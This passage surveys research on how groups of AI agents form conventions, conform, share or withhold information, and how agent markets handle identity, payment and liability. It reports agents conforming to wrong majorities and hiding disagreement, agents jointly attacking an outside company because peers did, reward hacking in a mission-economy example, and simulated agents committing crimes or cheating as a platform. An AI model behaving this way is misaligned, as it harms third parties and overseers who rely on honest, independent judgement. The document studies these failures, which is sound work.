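At first, two agents that choose at random match one time in ten. Agents tend to repeat a letter that has just worked and to switch after a failure. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a successful first meeting and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. A letter that gets ahead by luck therefore gains more users. If 12 of the 24 agents use F and the others are spread evenly over six letters, an agent that uses F has a 48% chance of matching its next partner,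 while any other agent has a 4% chance.

With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

### A preference that only the group has

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on the letter M rather than Q, although each letter should win equally often if the two are equally good and no agent favours one. With no history to go on, a single agent showed no clear preference, choosing M 5,079 times out of 10,000 and Q 4,921 times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

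The preference came from how the model reacted to an agent's record of past plays. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had failed with the same two plays in the opposite order should have chosen Q equally often, but did so only 45.1% of the time. By the third meeting, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and each extra success for M pushed the group further towards it.

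Llama 3 groups also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 groups did so in 36. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker because its groups split 26 to 14, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with pairs of words that carry social meaning. Choosing between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically on all four models, but groups settled on "her" on two models and "his" on the other two. These results show that a bias test on one agent can miss what a group will do, or predict the opposite. They don't reveal a group's attitude to anyone, because the words were only labels to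 match.

Tests on small groups can also mislead about how large groups will behave. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. Luck can decide the outcome in a small group, but it averages out as the group grows, until the model's slight bias determines the result. Some word pairs needed only two agents for this to happen, while others needed about 10,000. Flint and colleagues simulated the large groups using probabilities measured in the models, because running so many real agents would have cost too much.

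### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other one. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert everyone else. The "favoured" letter is the one that groups of agents running that model chose more often on their own.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the favoured letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
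|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The zero for Llama 3.1 means groups abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs and agents with a shorter memory, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

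A committed minority doesn't have to be hostile. A large retailer whose agents always insist on its own returns policy would have the same effect on agents that adapt to whoever they last dealt with. The retailer could gain from the new convention, while small shops and their customers would have to accept it.

### Whether the models already knew the game

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the game's rules and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that agents that played the game may have been reproducing published findings instead of forming a convention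 on their own.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models they questioned all assumed a single opponent. An agent that followed the textbook advice and stuck with its first successful letter would have prevented the group from agreeing, because different pairs succeed with different letters at first. Textbook knowledge also doesn't explain why groups favoured M, or why a minority could convert a group that already agreed.

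The reply is convincing about the bias and the minorities, but less so about agreement itself, which the models may well have learned from text about conventions. Agents that learned to converge this way still converge, so the origin of the behaviour matters mainly for predicting what they will do in unfamiliar market situations. A bigger limitation is that the agents in each group were nearly identical, as Lee and colleagues note, whereas agents in a real market will have different goals and often different models.

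### A thousand agents and two meaningless letters

In the naming game, agents have a memory and a reward but see only one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested agents that had no memory or reward but could see what every other agent had chosen. Their study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

Half the group began with one letter and half with another. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current letters, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The software swapped the two letters at random so that a preference for one letter couldn't decide the result.

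Nearly all of the ten models followed the same formula. Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that m is 0.2 when 60% support the first letter and 40% the second. The chance that an agent picks the first letter is

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If β is 0, agents choose at random. If β is 1, a 60% majority attracts an agent 60% of the time, so it doesn't grow. If β is 3, the same majority attracts an agent 77% of the time and grows quickly.

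A larger group needs a stronger pull toward the majority, β, to reach complete agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent disagrees with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. That number is below one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, however, β fell as the group grew.

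These two effects limit the size of group that can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits. All of these models are now old, so current ones may well agree in larger groups.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the roughly 150 to 300 people who can hold together as an informal group. The comparison is loose. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents only read a list of letters. De Marzo told Öz that the study had found a basic ingredient of coordination but had not shown agents working together on complex tasks.

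### From letters to real norms

The agents in these experiments chose among meaningless letters, so they had no stake in which one became the convention. The experiments are therefore good evidence that agents could settle on a file format or an order for making offers without anyone planning it. They are much weaker evidence about norms that require someone to give something up.

Suppose delivery agents get used to exchanging parcels on a residential street at 5 a.m. An agent that turns up at 9 will find nobody to take its parcel, so every agent keeps to 5, and the residents lose sleep. This is a good convention by the standards of the naming game, because the agents' choices match. The residents are third parties whose sleep doesn't count in anyone's score. No single agent can fix this by changing its own schedule, so someone would need the power to change the time for all of them.

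Agents can also get stuck on positions that they would not normally choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real opinions and tested nine models. The formula needed one more number, h, for the model's own preference:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a mild preference for the first opinion. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, an agent will still choose the second 94% of the time, and the group will keep it. If h is 1 and the same majority holds the second opinion, an agent will choose the first 69% of the time, and the group will soon return to it.

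Both cases occurred with Google's Gemma 3 model in groups of 50. Starting from an even split between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex, the groups always moved to self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with classification by biological sex, nearly every group stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups settled on renewables from any starting point.

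The first kind of group is open to manipulation. When 35 agents that never changed their minds joined the 50, influencing them only by adding to the count for one opinion, the group moved from self-identification to biological sex and stayed there after the 35 left. Even 225 such agents had no lasting effect on the preference for renewables. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get trapped on over 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. They call a trapped group "misaligned", meaning that it holds the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split, regardless of which position is better. The agents saw no arguments or evidence, which might have freed some groups.

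### What agents did on their own social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides a test outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 of the network's agents over its first month. In 130 of the 189 communities with enough posts to analyse, at least one recognisable type of post recurred.

Agents also objected when others broke the pattern. On 9 February, posts that "minted" a digital token made up 96% of everything published on the site. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about this in communities that had nothing to do with tokens, and 34% of them were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that the token posts had never reached. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm.

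Agents can complain about a flood of spam without sharing a norm, since each could have learned to dislike spam in training. About two-thirds of posts on Moltbook received no comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the agents there barely adjusted to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, and that no lasting leaders or shared memory developed. Posts may therefore have looked alike mainly because the agents ran on similar models with similar instructions. In the strict sense, agents follow a convention because others do, and there is little evidence of that on Moltbook.

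### Trade and rules without instructions

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) placed six agents in a small world without assigning them economic roles, whereas most experiments on trade tell agents that they are buyers or sellers. Each agent had an energy balance that fell every day, and it dropped out if its balance reached zero. Agents could send messages, hold elections and give energy to one another.

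When Zhang and Shang gave the agents no work, the agents exchanged 83 messages and chose how to share a public supply of energy, but none gave energy to another agent. The researchers then added three cybersecurity tasks a day, which weren't enough for everyone. The tasks earned agents 14, 22 and 34 units of energy, and the daily charge was 3 units. In 12 such worlds, half using GPT and half using DeepSeek, agents made 86 transfers, including loans. Of the 34 transfers to agents that could not cover their next daily charge, 30 kept the recipient active for another day.

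The transfers were small, averaging about 1.6 units, and in two of the worlds nobody transferred anything. Only one world had no work, so the contrast is suggestive rather than firm. But it makes sense that agents with nothing to produce had little to trade.

The power to assign tasks mattered more than the title of leader. In half of the 12 worlds, the winner of an election decided who got each task. In the other half, the winner had no power and the software assigned tasks at random. Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and inequality rose. They also left fewer days with no work assigned, and the longest time any agent went without a task fell by 1.5 days on average. In these worlds, agents also promised tasks to one another and traded votes for work. Both parties to such a trade gain, but an agent that was next in line for the task loses out.

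In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequence. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matching worlds, but agents still competed for control of the work. They made 36 promises of tasks and kept 9. When Zhang and Shang instead removed the instruction to survive but left the consequences in place, agents helped one another about as much as before.

Loans and political bargains arose without anyone suggesting them, but the researchers supplied the elections and the means of payment. This fits the earlier barter experiment by Imas and Krishnan, in which agents didn't invent money but traded well once they had it. Agents seem better at using institutions than at creating them, and the details of those institutions largely determine who gains.

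### Following the group when it is wrong

Unlike a convention such as which letter to use, a decision about whom to hire or where to send an ambulance can be wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the group 32% of the time. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve a task alone went along with a wrong group only 10.4% of the time. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which are also the tasks where a second opinion would be most useful.

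Agents may also hide their disagreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of a group's agents privately opposed a position, but many went along with it in discussion. When asked privately afterwards, agents underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points. Agents on three of the eight models conformed more than 83% of the time even when the prompt neither described the group's view nor asked them to fit in. Anderson describes a 2026 incident in which agents sharing a message board jointly attacked an outside company. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it.

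### When each agent holds part of the answer

Psychologists use a test called the hidden profile to study groups that ignore what their members know. Everyone receives a shared set of facts that favours a wrong choice, and each member also receives a private fact. The private facts together reveal the right choice, but no member knows which of their facts is private.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents that must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also all know that North Hill has only a school without privacy and that a mudslide blocks its footpaths. These shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice.

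One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the road to North Hill. If the agents don't combine them, they may choose the wrong route and put the evacuees in danger.

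Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human volunteers were right 38.5% of the time after a group discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models in 2026, with groups of four agents choosing between two options in areas such as hiring and investment. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group voted for the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and 17–36% of the time with the other models. Groups on every model except Mythos 5 therefore did worse than the 50% expected by chance, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and discussion usually failed to bring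 out the private facts that pointed to the right one.

The agents failed mainly because they didn't share facts, not because they reasoned badly about them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent share everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for groups using GPT-4.1, and from 17.3% to 98.2% for groups using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Merely asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information helped much less, raising accuracy to 46.7% on the three tasks where Li and colleagues tried it.

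Larger groups did worse, although companies often add agents to bring in more knowledge. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Adding an agent that always disagreed raised accuracy from 23% to 49% in GPT-4.1 groups but cut it from 89% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Flash groups.

A simple procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the best evidence and voted. On the same tasks, accuracy rose from below 18% to between 73% and 80% for all three models tested. The procedure didn't tell agents that their facts differed or require them to disclose everything, so a company could use it without knowing in advance where the crucial fact was.

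### When a source lies

Agents in a hidden-profile task need to take seriously what only one agent reports, but in Anthropic's other test the mistake was to believe every source. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based entirely on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the listener could have caught the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable.

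As one scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally scored closer to a listener that ignores the lying scout as soon as two others have contradicted it.

Making agents more sceptical would help with the liar but make the hidden-profile problem worse. Suppose that in 100 cases one agent contradicts the rest of its group. In 50 of them it is honest and has a fact that the others lack, and in the other 50 it is lying. If a listener believes the same share q of honest agents and liars, it is right about 50q of the honest ones and 50(1 − q) of the liars. The total is always 50, so changing q only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

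The listener does better only if it trusts some sources more than others. If it can tell honest agents from liars 80% of the time, it is right in 80 cases out of 100. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found this pattern in groups of language models, where accuracy was much higher when a model correctly identified its most reliable peer and dropped sharply when it picked the wrong one.

People rely on institutions for much of this sorting. As Anthropic points out, courts discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and the risk of a bad reputation discourages lying. Agents that meet once and keep no records have nothing comparable. The procedure that helped with hidden profiles doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees every agent a hearing, including a liar. Li and colleagues didn't test it with a liar in the group. That experiment would be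 useful, since a company that lets outside agents into its discussions will need to distinguish the one with the crucial fact from the one paid to mislead it.

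## Identity, responsibility and the rules of agent markets

When a supplier lies to a shop, the shop can stop buying from it, warn other shops or take it to court. Each of these responses requires the shop to know who the supplier is. Human traders usually have a lasting name, a reputation to lose and assets that a court can reach. An AI agent has none of these on its own, since its operator can delete it and start another in seconds.

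In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing captains who hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten who carry on come home with a catch. Norms, reputation and law give human captains a reason to turn back next time too. AI agents don't have these yet, so a well-behaved agent may lose business to a badly behaved one.

### Why reputation needs identity

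Suppose a seller of second-hand phones makes $10 on an honest sale and $100 by taking the money and sending an empty box. One fraud brings a bad review, and nobody buys from that seller again. A seller that expects to make more than ten sales under its name therefore earns more by staying honest.

Now suppose an agent runs the shop and can open a new account for $1. It can cheat every customer under a different name and make $99 each time. The reviews are accurate, but they describe names that the seller will never use again. Honesty pays only if a new name costs at least $90, which is the extra profit from cheating one customer.

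Buyers can impose that cost themselves by paying new sellers less until the sellers have built up a record. Honest newcomers then earn less because of other sellers' fraud. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that no arrangement does much better than making newcomers accept worse terms at first, as long as new names are free.

Agents complicate reputation in two ways. One operator can run a thousand accounts that praise each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. An agent's behaviour may also change while its name stays the same, because its operator can replace the underlying model overnight. In the simulated Nepalese town, switching models changed every outcome the researchers measured. Buyers will therefore learn more from a reputation if it belongs to the person or company running the agent and includes a record of which model made each sale.

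### Identifiers, proof of personhood and credentials

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes several tools for giving agents an identity. The simplest is a decentralised identifier, a unique code that an agent or its owner controls without a central registry. The code points to a file of cryptographic keys that others can use to check that a message came from that agent.

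An identifier shows that today's seller holds the same key as yesterday's, but it doesn't stop the seller from creating a new identifier. Some identifiers need no registration, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest using these for disposable agents. More durable ones record identity data on the Bitcoin blockchain. The longer an agent keeps one identifier, the more privacy its principal loses, because a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site that all see the same identifier can combine their records.

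Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a unique human being, without necessarily revealing the person's name. BrightID does this by checking a person's connections to people it has already verified. Worldcoin uses a device called the Orb to scan the iris and turn it into a code. If a market allows one account per person, the fraudulent seller can't just open a new account, unless it can pay other people to lend it their proofs. How much privacy users give up depends on the method. BrightID needs data on who is connected to whom. Worldcoin's system is meant to work without storing the scan, but users have to take this on trust, and they can't change their irises if the data is stolen, as they could a password.

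A verifiable credential is a signed statement by an issuer about the holder. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller has completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before dealing with the seller elsewhere. The buyer still has to trust the issuer. Fraudulent sellers won't show credentials that record their frauds, so buyers have to treat a missing credential as a warning, even though newcomers don't have one either. A credential reveals little if it confirms a single fact, such as the holder being over 18. A full sales history reveals much more, and if buyers contact the issuer to check a credential, the issuer can learn where the holder is trading.

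None of these tools necessarily gives a cheated buyer someone to sue. A market could do so by registering agents the way cars are registered, so that the public sees only a code but a court can get the owner's name. The registry would be a target for hackers, and whoever ran it could keep people out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues mention proposals to ban dealings with unregistered agents, which would greatly increase that power. For cheap goods, a deposit may be enough. A seller that would forfeit $100 for fraud has little reason to cheat someone over a cheap phone, and the buyer never needs to learn the seller's name. However, honest sellers without $100 to spare couldn't trade.

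### The sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues want these tools to support what they call a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify such economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone designs it and emergent if it develops as people adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how much the agents' markets and the rest of the economy affect each other.

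Anthropic's Project Deal was intentional and partly permeable. The company set the rules and people handed over real belongings, but each participant's $100 budget limited the damage agents could do. Shopping on Amazon with the AI assistant from the search company Perplexity is emergent and highly permeable. Nobody designed a separate market for it, and users pay for any mistake from their own accounts.

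Tomašev and colleagues expect agent economies to be emergent and permeable unless people deliberately change course. No single organisation can prevent this, since a bank that keeps agents out achieves little if every other bank lets them in. A failure among agents could then spread, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices.

One proposed safeguard is a separate currency for agents. If people could convert at most $50 a day into it, a panic among agents could drain no more than $50 a day from anyone's bank account. But agents are useful largely because they can buy real things, and losses can spread wherever people exchange the currency for money or goods. Tomašev and colleagues accept that an agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless.

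#### Auctions with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues propose settling conflicts between users by auction. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they suggest giving every user the same number of credits, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing time. The result should pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and remaining credits to their own.

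Suppose two families have 100 credits each and both want the last room at a beach hotel, where the only alternative is a room inland. The beach room is worth 30 credits more than the inland one to the first family and 50 more to the second. If the second family takes the beach room and pays the first family 20 credits, the first ends up with 120 credits and the second with 80. Neither family would then want to swap, because the first would gain a room worth 30 credits more to it but lose 40 credits, and the second would gain 40 credits but lose a room worth 50 more to it.

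Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would have no say. Someone with ten fake accounts would have 1,000 credits, so the scheme needs proof of personhood or something like it. The agents also have to know how much each family wants the beach room, but agents in Project Swap often misjudged which book their principal would prefer.

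The idea is most promising for resources that agents use directly and that have no price in money. For example, the agents that flooded Anthropic's computing queue would have had a reason to stop if each request had used up a credit from a fixed budget.

#### Mission economies

A "mission economy" would reward agents for progress towards a public goal, such as removing plastic from rivers. Contracts written in code could check the results and pay automatically. Part of each payment would go to other agents that had helped, for instance by supplying a map of where the plastic collects. Tomašev and colleagues think agents might be easier to coordinate this way than people, whose motives are more complicated.

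They also cite critics of mission-based policies in general, who object that they favour particular industries, impose goals from above and can set back other goals. Agents add the problem of reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing what it was for. If a scheme pays by the tonne for plastic collected from a river, an agent could buy waste plastic, have someone dump it upstream and then collect it. The recorded results would improve, but people living by the river would be worse off. Mission economies therefore seem best suited to goals whose achievement is hard to fake, and somebody with a democratic mandate still has to choose them.

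### Who controls access

An agent with excellent credentials is of little use if shops refuse to deal with it. A platform can supply its own agent, admit agents that users bring, or both. The platform's agent has reliable information about stock and delivery, but the platform has reason to make it favour the most profitable products. A user's own agent can compare several shops, although its maker may also earn commissions or collect data.

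The main legal test so far concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose optional assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant broke its terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's.

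The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on how the assistant works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is just a tool. The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

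On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court limited the ruling to these hacking laws and these facts, so it doesn't give agents a general right to shop wherever they like. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could try to close the accounts of customers who use Comet's assistant. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring claims against the users themselves. An agent that logs in from its maker's servers might fare worse than Comet, since its maker would be contacting the shop directly.

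The dispute also shows a weakness in schemes for identifying agents. Amazon can block Comet's assistant more easily if it identifies itself, but may struggle to distinguish it from a fraudster's program if it doesn't. Users' agents would have more reason to identify themselves if a platform that required identification also had to admit every agent that met its published safety conditions.

### Proving that the user agreed to pay

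Online payment systems generally assume that a person clicked the buy button. When an agent pays, the shop needs evidence that the user gave permission, and the user needs a way to dispute purchases that went beyond that permission. In 2025 several companies published technical standards, or protocols, for this purpose.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a buyer's permission in signed files called mandates. A runner might sign a mandate for size 9 running shoes at no more than $120, and the agent would attach it to the order. If the runner is present at checkout, they can approve the exact basket instead. In a dispute, the bank can compare the order with what the runner signed.

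OpenAI and the payments company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, first used for purchases inside ChatGPT. The agent gives the shop a payment token instead of a card number, and the token works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop can refuse the order, and it remains the seller if something goes wrong. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from other bots. Coinbase's x402 suits very small payments between programs. A website replies to a request with a price, and the agent pays in digital currency to get the page.

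These protocols solve different problems, so one purchase could use more than one of them. They all cover permission or payment rather than the quality of the deal, so the runner's mandate lets the agent pay $120 for shoes that another shop sells for $80. The protocols have had little testing in everyday disputes because agents make few purchases themselves.

### Who pays when an agent makes a bad deal

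Suppose a café owner's agent orders 1,000 litres of milk instead of 100, at $1 a litre, and the extra 900 litres go sour. The café, the dairy and the company that made the agent each want somebody else to bear the $900 loss.

#### Agency and contract law

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for somebody else, called the principal. A human agent's deals bind the principal if the agent had authority to make them, and can also bind the principal if it gave the other side good reason to believe the agent did. A human agent who acted without authority may have to compensate the other side. Software can't, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

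Courts have therefore mostly treated software as a tool of whoever uses it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms, so the café will probably have to pay for its milk.

It might have a defence if the dairy knew the order was a mistake, but that defence is hard to apply when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in Singapore in 2020, a fault at a digital currency exchange caused a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades. The Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, found no intention to exploit a mistake, and ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is less helpful with a language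 model, whose developer can't foresee the particular deals it will make.

#### Negligence and strict liability

The café could try to recover its loss from the agent's maker. In a negligence claim, it would have to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Some American courts use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution when B < pL, where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the chance of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm.

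Suppose an AI agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong and each mistake costs the customer $900, for an average loss of $0.90 an order. A check that catches half of these mistakes saves $0.45 an order. If the check costs $0.10 an order, a reasonable maker would add it. But a maker that adds the check isn't negligent, so its customers bear the remaining $0.45 an order.

Under strict liability, the maker would pay for those remaining mistakes even though it had taken reasonable care. It would probably add about $0.45 to the price of each order and would have a reason to look for a better check. But the café would have less reason to read its own orders.

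The café's claim faces other obstacles. Courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and the maker's terms of service may limit what it owes. A customer has an easier claim against a company whose own system misled them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

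#### The EU product liability directive

The European Union's new product liability directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

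The directive won't help the café, because only individuals can claim and purely financial losses don't count. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. A homeowner might have a claim if a defective agent bought the wrong battery for a heating system and the battery started a fire. The directive won't cover most of the bad bargains that agents make.

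#### Harm without a single culprit

Third parties have no contract to rely on, so they may need to find someone at fault, which is difficult when many agents cause the harm together. If 10,000 agents each check a hospital's booking system a little too often, patients who phone may not get through, even though no single agent made a noticeable difference.

In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, Rachman points out that law deals with individuals and organisations, and asks how it should treat a swarm of AI agents. List helped develop the idea of group agency, under which a company or a state counts as an agent with its own goals. The idea fits a team of agents working on one project better than it fits the hospital's callers, who have no shared goal. A company can pay damages because it has assets, but a group of agents would need insurance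 or a deposit before the patients could collect on a judgment against it.

### Rules enforced between agents

Liability compensates people after harm occurs. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested whether shared rules could prevent it. They simulated a town of ten agents running on a Grok model, which they chose because all ten Grok agents in an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI had died within four days. The agents could use 39 tools, four of which counted as crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson.

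In the prevention tests, software rejected these four tools before they had any effect. No crimes occurred in any of the eight runs. This result follows from the design, since the agents could not get around the software.

In the deterrence tests, crimes went ahead but agents could report them, and a proven report brought a penalty. In some runs, a signed record of every action showed whether a report was true. In the others, a report succeeded with a probability taken from Australian crime statistics. At first, agents had to walk to a police station to report anything, and few did. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes.

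| | Proof by chance | Proof from the signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes in five runs | 154 | 118 |
| Reports that succeeded | 42% | 92% |

The penalties were too small to make crime unprofitable. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating somebody and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss was about 69 points per crime. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

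A larger penalty might not have stopped the main offender, an agent called Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict". Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Penalized agents typically committed another crime one simulated hour later. The other agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 without it, but their prompts also told them how certain it was that crimes could be proved, so the warning may have mattered as much as the record. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported crimes, 32 times in all.

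In a separate test, signing every action without using the signatures made no meaningful difference to the agents' behaviour, so identity discourages misconduct only if somebody acts on what it reveals.

#### When the platform cheats

The test most relevant to markets divided the agents among three organisations. When one honest organisation ran the platform, it prevented every crime. A decentralised system in which each organisation kept a copy of the record and independently checked the others' actions also prevented every crime.

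Hyland-Wood and colleagues then programmed the organisation running the platform to cheat. Its agents committed 71 crimes in five runs. The organisation rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. Under the decentralised system, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions, because the other two organisations refused to confirm them. The agents kept sending complaints to the dishonest platform and never proposed to expel any agent of the organisation that cheated.

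The three researchers disclose that they designed parts of the decentralised system they tested. They registered their plans in advance and published their data, but all the agents ran on one model and none could attack the system itself. An action went ahead only if every other organisation approved it, so a dishonest organisation could have blocked its rivals' legitimate actions, but the test left out this obvious way to cheat. In a market, the approval rule would let each company veto its competitors' sales.

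Prevention also works only for rules that software can apply. A program can easily enforce a $500 spending limit or a cap of five job applications, but it can't reliably tell whether a permitted message is misleading or whether two sellers' friendly conversation is an agreement on prices. Agents may also switch to a harm that the rules still allow. In one run that set a limit for each crime, agents reached the limit for intimidation and switched to punching.

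Other work supports preventing bad deals rather than punishing them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than penalties or a court. But a mediator, like a platform, protects traders only if it is honest.

### One platform or several authorities

Someone still has to set the rules and hear complaints about them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that the usual idea of authorisation doesn't cover this. A user who sends an agent to buy something has authorised that deal. But thousands of such deals also produce going prices and standard terms, which nobody authorised and which limit what everyone's agents can agree to later.

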